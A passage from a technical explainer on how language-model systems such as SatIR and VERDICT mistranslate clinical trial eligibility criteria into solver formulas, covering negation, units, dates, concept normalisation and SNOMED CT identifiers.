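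SatIR is designed to keep such exclusions whole, but its splitting module had 98% precision, so it sometimes split a requirement that should have been left intact.

Replacing "or" with "and" has opposite effects depending on whether the phrase is negated. The condition ¬(renal disease ∨ hepatic disease) is equivalent to ¬renal disease ∧ ¬hepatic disease, so either disease excludes a person from the trial. With "and" inside the brackets, only people with both diseases are excluded, and the trial admits too many people. In an inclusion criterion, the same error admits too few. For example, a trial for people with "type 1 or type 2 diabetes" would require both types at once.

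"And" and "or" are easy to confuse because, in everyday English, "exclude patients with renal and hepatic disease" usually means patients with either. Some criteria are ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, reviewed cases in which SatIR disagreed with it, and attributed one disagreement to an "and/or" that permits different readings.

Conditional requirements cause similar errors. Suppose the invented trial added "women must have a negative pregnancy test". The faithful formula is "female → negative pregnancy test", which is true for every man. The mistranslation "female ∧ negative pregnancy test" differs only in its connective, but it rejects all men, including the 58-year-old in the note. If a translator drops "female" and keeps only the test, the formula requires a negative pregnancy test from him too.

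A negation error can also reverse a whole requirement. Zhou and colleagues found that SatIR had reversed the age requirement for one trial, which caused failures for two of the test patients. SatIR parses each trial once and stores the result, so the same faulty formula would also apply to later patients.

### Ranges, comparison signs and missing conditions

"Aged 18 to 65" sets two limits. If the translator keeps only "age ≥ 18", the atom correctly states the lower limit, and someone who checks the formula one atom at a time will find nothing wrong. Only a reader who checks the text for an upper limit will notice the omission.

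A wrong comparison sign affects only patients exactly on the limit. "Below 9%" excludes a value of 9.0%, while "aged 18 to 65" normally includes people aged 65. The right sign can also depend on how the program stores the number. SatIR declares age as a real number, so if a record gives an age of 65.5, the atom "age ≤ 65" is false, although most people would call that patient 65. The atom "age < 66" gives the expected result for both 65 and 65.5.

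It can be hard to say which inequality sign is faithful to the text. One trial accepted patients "over 15 years", and SatIR used a strict sign, so the formula ruled out a patient aged exactly 15. Zhou and colleagues list this as a failure, but a literal reader would also require an age above 15. A patient aged 15 and a half meets that requirement, although the note may say only "15-year-old". The formula followed the words closely but probably missed what the trial's designers meant.

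Omitting a condition can make a formula more permissive or more restrictive. Without the HbA1c atom, the invented trial admits people with poorly controlled diabetes. Without the word "severe", it rejects people with mild renal impairment who are not on dialysis, and without the exception it rejects people who are on dialysis. The last two omissions make the trial more restrictive because they occur inside a negation. Removing an atom from a list joined by "and" makes the list easier to satisfy, so an exclusion built on that list applies to more people.

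In one such exclusion described by Zhou and colleagues, the trial excluded patients using specific numerical limits, but SatIR's program excluded anyone diagnosed with a blood cell disorder. The broader formula rejected a patient with such a disorder. They add that the patient should arguably have been excluded anyway, so the decision may have been right even though the formula was wrong.

A translation can also add conditions that are not in the text. SatIR gave the adult group of one trial an age limit of under 19, which does not fit any ordinary meaning of "adult". In the bacterium study, the definition of "postmenopausal" became an entry requirement.

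Some omissions are deliberate. VERDICT, a 2026 system from the Stanford group behind SatIR, decides whether a patient is eligible for a trial that a search has already found. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how VERDICT reuses SatIR's trial parser, has a language model read the patient's note for only the facts that the trial's formula needs, and uses a solver to make the decision. Before reading any note, VERDICT sets aside atoms that mainly concern the strength of the evidence or how a doctor established a condition. If the invented trial required a second laboratory test to confirm the diabetes, VERDICT might never look for that test in the note.

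### How many criteria come out right

VERDICT's developers had GPT-5-mini write formulas for 348 criteria from 40 trials, then used a different language model to compare the formulas with the original text. The judge's instructions were lenient and allowed reasonable paraphrases, the splitting of a criterion into parts, and standard default choices about data types.

| Unit | Correct | Checked | Share correct |
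|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | 1,088 | 1,092 | 99.6% |
| Whole criterion | 328 | 348 | 94.3% |

Of the 20 faulty criteria, eight had wrong nesting or conditional structure, seven had a mishandled negation, four lacked a condition and one had a condition whose meaning had changed.

Wrong atoms alone can't explain the gap between the two percentages. The average criterion has about 3.1 atoms (1,092 ÷ 348). If an atom is correct with probability 1,088/1,092, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance that all the atoms in a criterion are correct is:

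```
(1,088 / 1,092)^3.14 ≈ 98.9%
```

That would mean about four faulty criteria among the 348, but the judge found 20. Fifteen of them had errors in nesting or negation, which can occur even when every atom is right. Most of the loss is therefore structural, and a high score for atoms is weak evidence that the complete criterion is faithful.

The judge found four wrong atoms but only one criterion with a changed meaning, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Several wrong atoms could belong to one criterion, or the four wrong atoms could be the four missing conditions. The count of structural errors is 15 in either case.

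The developers counted incomplete ranges separately, such as "aged 18 to 65" translated only as "age at least 18", because the part that remained was correct. They found such ranges in at least four of the 40 trials. By the definition of faithfulness used here, a range with a missing limit is an error. If each of the four trials had one such criterion, and none of those was already among the 20, counting them as errors would lower the share of correct criteria from 94.3% to 93.1%.

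Eligibility depends on all of a trial's criteria together, and the trials had 8.7 criteria on average. If errors were independent, the chance that every criterion in an average trial is correct would be:

```
0.943^8.7 ≈ 60%
```

On the same assumption, a trial with three criteria would be fully correct about 84% of the time, and one with 20 criteria about 31% of the time. If the incomplete ranges affected exactly four trials and were unrelated to the other errors, the chance that an average trial is fully correct would fall from 60% to about 54%.

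Treating errors as independent is a rough assumption, because complicated trials probably contain several errors each, which would leave more of the other trials without any. Without counting the ranges, at least half of the 40 trials must be fully correct, since 20 faulty criteria can affect at most 20 trials. The sample is also small, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share of correct criteria runs from 91% to 96%. The interval would probably be wider if it allowed for similar errors within a trial. The lenient judge may also have passed some formulas that a strict clinician would reject.

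For SatIR's modules, people did the checking, and the recall figures allow a similar estimate. A requirement that needed phrase expansion, explicit logic, splitting and concept linking would get through without a missed operation only about 80% of the time if the misses were independent:

```
0.944 × 0.945 × 0.925 × 0.965 ≈ 80%
```

This estimate ignores the repairs that Zhou and colleagues expect later modules to make. Such repairs could explain VERDICT's 94.3%, since VERDICT uses an adapted version of the same parser. A simpler possible explanation is that few requirements need all four operations. The two evaluations used different trials and different kinds of judge, so comparing them can't distinguish between these explanations.

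Using an earlier version of the categories, the module that sorts requirements into screening roles got about 37 of 460 assignments wrong. A wrong role doesn't change the formula, but it changes how strictly the system applies it.

In a test of VERDICT on 363 patient–trial pairs, parsing errors changed ten decisions. Five came from conditions whose meaning the parser changed, two from errors in nesting or conditional structure, two from errors in negation and one from an "or" that the parser read as "and". Changed meanings caused half of the altered decisions, but accounted for only one of the 20 faulty criteria in the audit.

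Part of the reason is how errors are counted. A faulty criterion counts once in the audit, but it can alter the decision for every patient paired with that trial. An error also affects a decision only if a patient falls into the group that the formula treats wrongly. The "unless" error in the invented criterion would change no decisions in a test set without dialysis patients, however large the set.

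### Uncertain findings

The note's "possible neuropathy" means that a doctor has considered neuropathy and not confirmed it. SatIR's parser can faithfully record it as a suspicion, but the system then expands each patient's facts with a fixed list of rules before it searches for trials. Some of the rules are:

```
suspicion of X  →  finding of X
suspicion of X  →  diagnosis of X
finding of X    →  diagnosis of X
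finding of X    →  clinical signs of X
symptoms of X   →  finding of X
```

The list also contains rules that derive a suspicion from each of the other relations. Together, the rules make SatIR's five relations for conditions equivalent, so from any one of a suspicion, a finding, a diagnosis, symptoms or clinical signs of neuropathy, the program can derive the other four. This departs from SatIR's formal definitions, in which a finding does not imply a diagnosis.

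Zhou and colleagues describe this rule layer as oriented towards recall, meaning that they would rather show a patient too many trials than miss a suitable one. The rules have that effect when a trial requires neuropathy, because a man with a possible diagnosis stays in the results. But if a trial excludes neuropathy, the same inference would reject him because of an unconfirmed diagnosis.

The list contains a similar rule for procedures. If a patient needs to undergo a procedure, SatIR infers that the patient is undergoing it and has undergone it. Suppose a second patient's note says "severe renal impairment, needs dialysis". SatIR would infer that this patient is on dialysis and apply the exception in the invented criterion, although the trial's text excludes the patient until dialysis begins. Even with a perfect extraction and a faithful formula for the criterion, the rule connecting them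 would make the decision wrong.

### A relative's condition

"Father on dialysis" contains no negation or number, and a parser can get it wrong simply by dropping one word. The effect on the result depends on the patient's own kidneys and on which formula the system uses for the exclusion. Consider two patients who are not on dialysis but whose fathers are:

| Patient's kidneys | Formula for the exclusion | Dialysis recorded correctly | Father's dialysis given to the patient |
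|---|---|---|---|
| severe impairment (text excludes) | faithful | rejects | **admits** |
| severe impairment (text excludes) | exception as second exclusion | rejects | rejects |
| severe impairment (text excludes) | inner "not" lost | **admits** | rejects |
| healthy (text admits) | faithful | admits | admits |
| healthy (text admits) | exception as second exclusion | admits | **rejects** |
| healthy (text admits) | inner "not" lost | admits | admits |

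Bold type marks the wrong decisions. With the faithful formula, misattributing the dialysis leads to the admission of a patient who should be excluded. The error does not change the decision for a patient with healthy kidneys, so it stays hidden.

If the formula treats the exception as a second exclusion, the misattribution makes the system reject a healthy candidate, which might lead someone to discover both mistakes. If the formula instead omits the inner "not", the two mistakes cancel out for the patient with severe impairment, and the system correctly rejects that patient despite misreading both the criterion and the note. A test that compares only final decisions would count this as a success.

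The man in the invented note falls between these cases because his note doesn't mention his own kidneys. If the parser assigns his father's dialysis to him, Z3 can no longer find the witness that violated the criterion, so it returns "unsat" in the stricter test of whether the note entails the criterion. That result amounts to a proof that he is eligible. The proof is valid for the facts supplied, but it rests on his father's treatment. A coordinator who relied on it would have no reason to ask for a kidney test.

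If a formula leaves out the patient variable, only the supporting words show that a relative's condition was attributed to the patient. VERDICT gives the model a written definition of each atom to look for in the note. A definition such as "the patient, not a relative, currently receives dialysis" would leave less room for this error than the atom's name alone.

### How often patient facts are wrong

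Errors in parsing patient notes have been measured less directly than errors in parsing trial criteria, which have been audited. Zhou and colleagues reviewed SatIR's failures and traced 14 to the parsing of patient notes, 13 to the parsing of trials, and 30 to other sources within the system, such as assumptions about missing facts. The patient-note failures they describe are mostly conditions the parser didn't record or infer. Intermittent claudication, which is leg pain brought on by walking, accounts for several of them. None of the descriptions mentions a relative's illness or a lost negation in a note.

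That is weak evidence that such errors are rare. The review covered only cases in which SatIR and the GPT-5 judge disagreed, so it would miss extraction errors that left the search result unchanged. The notes were also short. SatIR and VERDICT both used a test collection whose longer patient descriptions average 78 words, according to Ghosh and colleagues. A collection of real hospital records from 2018 has about 2,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per patient. Longer records can include more family history, old diagnoses and ruled-out conditions.

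VERDICT's results show how often extracted facts contradict one another. Like SatIR's formulas, VERDICT's include rules that connect related facts, such as the rule that severe renal impairment implies renal impairment. When the extracted facts break such a rule, a language model rereads the note and proposes the smallest correction. This happened for about 27% of the 552 patient–trial pairs in one test. The figure doesn't give the number of wrong facts, and it leaves out errors that contradict no other fact, such as recording the father's dialysis as the patient's in the invented example.

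The standard benchmarks can't easily measure these errors. Ghosh and colleagues examined five public collections for matching patients to trials. One is scored on decisions about individual criteria and the other four on ranked lists of trials, so misreading "possible" or "father" lowers the score only if it changes a decision or a ranking. They also cite a review of 519 biomedical studies with language models, which found that fewer than 5% used real patient data.

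Tests of clinical reasoning suggest one way that uncertainty could be lost. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) presents a small benchmark that includes judging whether the evidence supports a claim, regardless of who made it. The paper treats every statement in a clinical record as someone's assertion, which may be mistaken. In "possible neuropathy", the word "possible" marks the doubt, but "neuropathy" alone can also be one doctor's unconfirmed opinion.

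Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 25% accuracy across the benchmark's four kinds of task. They averaged 91.8% on paired questions that tested for the relevant medical knowledge and the ability to recognise its correct use. Among other errors, the models tended to accept an authority's claim when the evidence contradicted it.

Those results come from ten examples per task and from models that newer ones have since replaced, and the tasks required inference rather than extraction, so they can't supply an error rate for clinical notes. Some translation systems, such as LINC, produce several versions and take a majority vote. The models in Jullien and colleagues' benchmark gave the same answer in most repeated attempts, with an average consistency of 0.87, even though most of their answers were wrong. Voting can remove occasional slips, but if a model misreads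 "unless" or "father on dialysis" the same way each time, the vote will select the wrong formula.

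## Normalisation that changes the meaning

A translator can put every "and", "not" and "unless" in the right place and still get a criterion wrong, because some errors arise when a system replaces words, units and dates with standard forms. Normalisation preserves meaning if the replacement doesn't change which patients satisfy the formula. Let φ be the formula that matches the text exactly, and φ′ the formula after the replacement. Then, for every patient p:

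```
φ(p) ↔ φ′(p)
```

A normalised criterion must give the same result as the original for every possible patient, including types of patient that no test set contains. Changing "HbA1c below 9%" to "HbA1c below 10%" makes no difference to the man in the invented note, but it admits a patient at 9.5%. Normalising a patient's note must not change which criteria the patient meets.

A system can guarantee that normalisation preserves meaning by using only replacements that are equivalent to the original words, so that each entails the other. For example, it can replace "T2DM" with "type 2 diabetes", but not "severe renal impairment" with "renal impairment", because a patient with mild impairment fits only the second description.

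### Abbreviations and rewording

Software has to expand an abbreviation before it can look up the term, and the right expansion depends on context. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model maps medical terms to the standard concepts of OMOP, a common format for health records from different institutions. Given "CP", the model infers "chest pain", searches the OMOP vocabulary for that phrase and chooses among the results. In a child's neurology record, "CP" often means cerebral palsy. If the model still inferred "chest pain", the search would return a real code for the wrong condition.

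Formalisation systems also reword whole sentences, and SatIR does so several times before it writes code. Even a faithful rewording can change a language model's later output. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, tested this on 200 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones and reframing the question. Its instructions prohibited changes to negation, timing, severity, doses, numbers or units.

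The team checked the rewordings with three models that estimate whether one sentence entails another. At least two of them had to find entailment in both directions. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after two language models and a clinician reviewed them. The 224 that failed the entailment test may include some harmless ones, so they don't give an error rate for GPT-4o-mini. The team avoided the more common similarity scores because these can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as similar.

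Sixteen small open models then answered the original and reworded questions. On average, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the model's answer, depending on the model and question set. For 15% to 37% of the questions, the model was right on at least one version and wrong on another. Reframing the question and switching to everyday language caused the most changes, while expanding or shortening abbreviations caused few.

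These models had at most eight billion parameters, and the team ran them in a compressed form that made some less stable. They chose answers rather than writing formulas. The study shows that small models can react to wording alone, but it doesn't measure how often a current model would write different formulas for two faithful versions of a criterion.

### Units

The invented note gives HbA1c in mmol/mol, and the criterion gives it as a percentage. The standard conversion is:

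```
HbA1c (%) = 0.09148 × HbA1c (mmol/mol) + 2.152
          = 0.09148 × 65 + 2.152
          ≈ 8.1
```

The man therefore meets the "below 9%" criterion. If the parser drops the unit, Z3 evaluates 65 < 9.0 as false and excludes him without returning an error, because both values are real numbers.

The same mistake can also admit a patient who should be excluded. Suppose the trial had written its limit as "below 75 mmol/mol" and a patient's note gives 10%, which is about 86 mmol/mol. Without the units, the solver compares 10 with 75 and admits the patient.

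A model can also convert a value that needs no conversion. If it treats 9.8% as 9.8 mmol/mol, the formula above turns it into 3.0%, and a patient who doesn't meet the criterion is recorded as meeting it. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) lists unit conversions "invented for supplied inputs" among the main errors that remained after corrections to its system. By contrast, a library of coded calculators was right on all 440 cases it covered and gave no answer for the others. The benchmark used American conventions, so the study did not test laboratory values in mmol/L or dates in day/month/year order.

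Even a correct conversion can change whether a patient qualifies when the value is at a limit. An HbA1c of 53 mmol/mol is the usual equivalent of 7%, but the formula above gives 7.0004%. A solver that applies "at most 7%" to the unrounded number rejects the patient. A widely used version with rounded constants, 0.0915 and 2.15, gives 6.9995% and admits the patient. Rounding the result to one decimal place before the comparison gives 7.0% with either formula.

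Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, counted unit conversion errors in a benchmark of 940 medical calculations. In their example, a model uses 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the correct figure would be about 1.5 mg/dL. They tried two aids with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. One retrieved the correct medical formula, and the other had the model write Python code for the calculation.

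| Method | Unit conversion errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 204 | 426 |
| Code only | 181 | 91 |
| Formula retrieval only | 107 | 318 |
| Both | 83 | 74 |

Running code removed most of the arithmetic errors but few of the unit errors, because a program can do the arithmetic correctly on the wrong quantity. Retrieval helped more with units, probably because a retrieved formula shows which units to use. The language model that categorised the errors put units misread from the note in a separate category, so the table probably understates unit errors.

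Outside medicine, *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested models on the same quantity written in different units and notations. Of 301 wrong answers by a Mistral model on unit conversion, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. This pattern would result from keeping the number and changing only the unit, as when 2,500 mg becomes 2,500 g. These error counts cover one model and four types of question. Some apparent failures were only failures of format. One small Qwen model scored 34.7% on answers in scientific notation, but 98.5% once a fixed rule rewrote them in a form the scoring program could read.

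Haemoglobin is commonly reported in g/dL or g/L, which differ by a factor of ten. If a trial requires at least 10 g/dL and the parser drops the unit from "95 g/L", 95 is compared with 10 and the patient passes, although the true value is 9.5 g/dL.

A range check would catch some of these errors, since no patient has an HbA1c of 65%. Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026) designed the database assistant in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* to check units and declared ranges, but have not yet evaluated that stage.

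Range checks can't help when the text gives no unit and the value is possible in either one. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT models, "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" That is dangerously low in mg/dL and dangerously high in mmol/L. The models treated it as one or the other without asking for the unit. A parser should record such a number with an unknown unit, because choosing a unit would add a fact that the text doesn't contain.

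### Dates and time windows

The words "diagnosed 2023" give a year, but many databases require a full date. The choice of date makes no difference to the invented criterion, which allows five years. Suppose instead that the trial required a diagnosis within the past three years, and that the doctor wrote the note on 1 July 2026:

| Stored form of "2023" | Time since diagnosis | Result |
|---|---|---|
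| 1 January 2023 | 3.5 years | rejects |
| 31 December 2023 | 2.5 years | admits |
| year only (2026 − 2023) | 3 years | admits |
| any day in 2023 | 2.5 to 3.5 years | undecided |

Only the last row preserves the meaning. The other three give a definite answer that the note doesn't support.

*CliniCIRCA* (2026) reports many errors of this kind in a system that builds timelines from mental health notes. Reviewers checked the timelines for 52 notes and found 608 errors involving time. In 175 of them, the system took a long-standing fact, usually a medication from before the admission, and gave it an exact or approximate time tied to the admission. A language model acting as judge found 602 errors in total but missed 169 of those 175. Its total was close to the reviewers' only because it also flagged 200 errors that they had not.

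A relative date also needs a reference date. If a 2021 note reads "diagnosed three years ago", the diagnosis dates from 2018. A system that counts back from 2026 gets 2023 and wrongly admits the patient to the invented trial.

Ordinary code does calendar arithmetic easily, so one remedy is to have a model find the time phrase and a program calculate the date. Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, tested this on instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks". A small trained model marked the action and the time phrase and linked them, and fixed code converted the phrase to a number of days after the visit. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.997 for getting both the action and the date right, and 0.986 on types of action absent from its training data. GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which produced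 the dates directly, identified the actions almost perfectly but scored only 0.51 to 0.57 for action and date together.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the notes, so real notes may be harder. Both comparison models had to link the phrases and do the arithmetic in one step, so the gap doesn't show how much of the problem was arithmetic. Separating the steps still has a practical advantage, because if the system gives a wrong date, a person can see whether it linked the wrong phrase or miscalculated.

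Expressions such as "two weeks after surgery" are harder for fixed rules to normalise because they depend on another event. In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a short program for each time expression, which a computer runs. They used large models to generate training examples, checked the examples by running the code, and trained small models that outperformed the large ones.

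The rule for comparing two time windows can also change the meaning. Suppose a trial excludes anyone who has been on dialysis in the past year, and a patient has been on dialysis for three years. Zhou and colleagues describe two tests for SatIR. Under one, any overlap between the exclusion window and the time when the fact definitely held excludes the patient. Under the other, the exclusion window must contain the patient's whole window. Taken literally, the second test lets this patient in, because the three years of dialysis extend beyond the one-year exclusion window. Yet Zhou and colleagues list one failure as a bug because the software tested for overlap instead of containment.

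### Doses and frequencies

A daily dose combines an amount, a frequency and a period. Suppose the invented trial also required at least 1,000 mg of metformin a day, and a note reads "metformin 500 mg twice daily". The patient takes 1,000 mg a day and qualifies. If the parser keeps the amount but loses "twice", the solver compares 500 with 1,000 and rejects the patient.

*Automatic Posology Structuration* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) studies converting French prescriptions into separate fields. An instruction to take one ampoule every two months becomes quantity 1, frequency 1, period 2 and unit "month". Swapping the frequency and the period gives two ampoules every month, four times the intended dose, though every field still holds a valid value.

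The team counted an answer as correct only if every field was right. With simple prompts, seven general-purpose models scored between 6% and 51%. Fine-tuned models matched the company's older system of trained components and hand-written rules. A combination of the two reached 91%. It used the older system by default and called the language model when confidence in the older system's output was low. The general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

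Missing or unusual units also cause errors. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) covers prescription records for opioid addiction treatment from several clinics. The daily quantity was usually a number of tablets or films, but occasionally it was a mass, such as 250 g, which the models extracted as 250 units a day. The team added unit normalisation and plausibility checks. For one clinic, they also filled in missing daily quantities with the typical value for the same drug. That may be reasonable for statistics about a clinic, but a formula about one patient would then present a typical dose as a recorded one.

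Drug names need normalising too. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) warns that two sources can appear to disagree when equivalent expressions receive different labels. RxNorm, the standard US drug vocabulary, is sometimes ambiguous and doesn't cover every expression. If a trial's formula uses one label for metformin and the patient's record uses another, the solver treats them as different drugs.

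### Broader and narrower concepts

Replacing a concept with a broader one changes the result in a predictable direction. Let N be the narrower concept, B the broader one and R the rest of the criterion:

```
N(p) → B(p)                        every N is a B
N(p) ∧ R(p)   →  B(p) ∧ R(p)       in a requirement
¬B(p) ∧ R(p)  →  ¬N(p) ∧ R(p)      under a negation
```

The second line means that anyone who met the original requirement also meets the broader one, so the replacement can admit more patients but never fewer. The third line means that anyone not excluded by the broader criterion would not have been excluded by the original either, so the replacement can exclude more patients but never fewer.

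| Replacement in the invented criterion | Position | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| type 2 diabetes → diabetes | requirement | admits people with type 1 diabetes |
| severe renal impairment → renal impairment | exclusion | rejects people with mild impairment who are not on dialysis |
| dialysis → renal replacement therapy | exception to the exclusion | admits a transplant recipient with severe renal impairment |

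Renal replacement therapy includes dialysis and transplants. Broadening "dialysis" to this term admits more patients because the exception sits under two negations, which cancel. In general, a broader concept admits more patients if it sits under an even number of negations and fewer if the number is odd. A narrower concept has the opposite effect. The "if" part of an if-then rule counts as one negation, because A → B means ¬A ∨ B. The direction is not predictable for a concept inside an "if and only if", because the concept appears both with and without a negation.

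The same rule applies to numbers and time windows. Changing "diagnosed in the past five years" to "ever diagnosed" broadens the criterion, so a requirement admits too many people and an exclusion rejects too many.

A mapping table that always replaces "severe renal impairment" with "renal impairment" is therefore harmless in some formulas and harmful in others. Zhou and colleagues accept an exact match or a broader concept for the diseases a trial targets, which SatIR uses to find candidate trials, but only an exact match for eligibility criteria. A target that is too broad adds some irrelevant trials to a search, but a broadened exclusion can remove a suitable trial without anyone noticing.

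When normalisation changes the patient's facts, the effect depends on what the solver checks. If the parser records "T2DM" as just "diabetes", the facts become vaguer. If the solver checks whether the facts and the criterion can be true together, vaguer facts can only increase the number of patients who match. If it checks whether the facts prove the criterion, vaguer facts can only reduce that number. Adding a detail that the note lacks has the opposite effects. This assumes that the system fills in no default values.

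Patient notes are often vaguer than trial criteria, so SatIR has a language model decide which details a doctor might have left out. A patient with "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, but not one for ruptured suppurative appendicitis, because a doctor would almost certainly have recorded those details. Zhou and colleagues traced eight of SatIR's failures to this step. In one, SatIR missed a trial that required a primary malignant neoplasm of the esophagus because the patient's recorded diagnosis was "neoplasm of esophagus".

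### Concepts of the wrong category

Some wrong codes are neither broader nor narrower than the right one. In SatIR's evaluation, the parser coded the target of a cervical cancer trial as "cervical cancer screening", and the system missed the trial for one patient under all three of its search objectives. Screening is a procedure and cancer is a disease, so a woman can have had the test without having the cancer, or the reverse.

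Because neither concept entails the other, the direction rule does not prevent errors. In both requirements and exclusions, the replacement can wrongly admit some patients and wrongly reject others. SatIR's rules also change the category of "possible neuropathy" by treating it as a diagnosis. Another trial's target was a group of people, adolescents at risk of depression and suicide, but the parser gave it a code for a medical finding, which Zhou and colleagues judged a poor fit.

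Moving between categories is valid when a concept's definition supports it. SNOMED CT defines postoperative haemorrhage as bleeding after a surgical procedure, so SatIR can infer from it that the patient has had surgery. The reverse inference is invalid because most people who have surgery don't have a haemorrhage.

### Near matches and uncoded phrases

If the ontology has no exact concept for "severe renal impairment", a parser has four options:

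| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Broader concept, "renal impairment" | rejects people with mild impairment who are not on dialysis |
| Narrower concept, "end-stage renal disease" | admits people with severe impairment that is not yet end-stage |
| Broader concept with "severe" attached | faithful, if the patient's record uses the same form |
| No code, only a description | the exclusion has no effect until someone supplies a value |

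The right choice depends on whether a later step checks the result. In a first search, a system can safely broaden a requirement or narrow an exclusion, because a later step can reject the extra patients. A final decision has no later check, so if the third option isn't available, the phrase should stay uncoded. A person can see the gap and fill it, whereas a near match makes the answer look complete.

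Leaving a phrase uncoded can block a match. Zhou and colleagues list two failures involving a trial for "acutely ill children with suspected serious infection", a group with no common medical term in the ontology. Close but separate codes can also block a match. SNOMED CT has one code for bipolar I disorder with a current depressed episode and another for the same disorder with a most recent depressed episode. One patient had the first code and a trial used the second, so SatIR did not match the patient to the trial.

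Ahn and colleagues tested how much a terminology search helps with coding. They counted it as a failure if the model found no concept, returned an identifier that doesn't exist, or returned a real identifier that belongs to a different concept. On 48 drug terms, the model found a valid concept for every term when it could search the OMOP vocabulary. Without the search, it failed on all 48, returning five non-existent identifiers and 43 real identifiers whose names didn't match the drug. Checking only that each code exists would have missed those 43 errors.

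In a second test, the system coded 150 terms for measurements, procedures and drugs, which human experts had already mapped for a hospital database. Two other experts each rated half of the terms, scoring both the old and the new mappings as 0 for completely wrong, 1 for usable or 2 for optimal. The system returned a real concept for all 150 terms and the original experts for 142. The scores for those 142 were:

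| Score | Language model with search | Original experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (optimal) | 99 | 91 |
| 1 (usable) | 31 | 16 |
| 0 (completely wrong) | 12 | 35 |

The model's average was higher, at 1.61 against 1.39, and the difference was statistically significant. However, only one person rated each term, so we don't know how far the two raters would have agreed. The search removed non-existent codes, but the model still made 12 completely wrong choices.

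The 31 "usable" mappings are harder to judge. A slightly broader concept may be good enough for a hospital database, but its effect in a trial formula depends on whether it appears under a negation, and the score doesn't record whether a mapping was too broad or too narrow. The comparison also leaves out the eight terms the original experts had not mapped. The model returned a real concept for each, but the published scores don't show whether those concepts fitted or whether the experts were right to leave the terms uncoded.

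## Medical codes that are invalid, outdated or wrong

Once a system has chosen a concept, it needs that concept's code so that the trial's formula and the patient's record refer to the same thing. A language model can write the code digit by digit, the way it writes words, but the result may be a code that doesn't exist, one that the ontology has retired, or one for a different concept.

Z3 accepts invalid, outdated and wrong codes because it treats a code as an arbitrary name. Suppose the translator writes a non-existent code for severe renal impairment in the invented exclusion. No patient record contains that code and no subsumption rule mentions it, so the solver can always set its variable to false, and the exclusion rejects nobody. A retired code has the same effect if the hospital's records use its replacement. A real code for the wrong concept is worse in one respect, because it can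 match records and produce a definite wrong answer.

### The parts of an identifier

A SNOMED CT identifier is a number of 6 to 18 digits. SNOMED International, which maintains the ontology, describes the identifier's structure in *SCTID Representation*. The last digit is a check digit, and the two digits before it are the partition. In the longer format, the seven digits before the partition are the namespace, which identifies the organisation that created the entry. The remaining digits are the item identifier.

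| Identifier | Item | Namespace | Partition | Check digit | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 233604007 | 233604 | none | 00 | 7 | the concept "pneumonia" |
| 1290989121103 | 129 | 0989121 | 10 | 3 | a concept from an extension |
| 1572871000006117 | 157287 | 1000006 | 11 | 7 | a description from an extension |

An extension is a set of additional entries that a country or company maintains. According to SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier*, the values 00 and 10 mark concepts, 01 and 11 mark descriptions (the names attached to concepts), and 02 and 12 mark relationships. The number in the bottom row of the table comes from Kavanagh (2019), in *SNOMED Extensions*, a thread on a health-data forum. Another participant recognised it as a description from its second-last digit and traced its namespace to a British supplier of medical software. The number's check digit is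 correct, but a search of the concepts will not find it.

The item identifier in a SNOMED CT code carries no meaning. SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits* explains that editors usually issue these numbers in the arbitrary order in which they add entries, and that the only way to learn what an identifier means is to look up the whole number. This makes SNOMED CT harder for a language model than ICD-10, the classification of diseases that hospitals use for billing and statistics. An ICD-10 code starts with a letter for the broad group of conditions, so a model that knows the disease can work out part of the code, whereas it has to have memorised the whole of a SNOMED CT item identifier.

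### Working out the check digit

The check digit depends on all the other digits. SNOMED CT uses a method by the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff, for which SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* supplies the tables and sample code. A program starts with a running value of 0 and goes through the digits from right to left. For each digit it does two lookups:

```
running value ← D( running value, F(position mod 8, digit) )
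```

Positions count from 0 at the right-hand end. The identifier passes if the final running value is 0. The two tables are:

```
F: row = position mod 8          D: row = running value
   column = digit                   column = result from F

     0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9              0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
0    0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9         0    0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
1    1 5 7 6 2 8 3 0 9 4         1    1 2 3 4 0 6 7 8 9 5
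2    5 8 0 3 7 9 6 1 4 2         2    2 3 4 0 1 7 8 9 5 6
3    8 9 1 6 0 4 3 5 2 7         3    3 4 0 1 2 8 9 5 6 7
4    9 4 5 3 1 2 6 8 7 0         4    4 0 1 2 3 9 5 6 7 8
5    4 2 8 6 5 7 3 9 0 1         5    5 9 8 7 6 0 4 3 2 1
6    2 7 9 3 8 0 6 4 1 5         6    6 5 9 8 7 1 0 4 3 2
7    7 0 4 6 9 1 3 2 5 8         7    7 6 5 9 8 2 1 0 4 3
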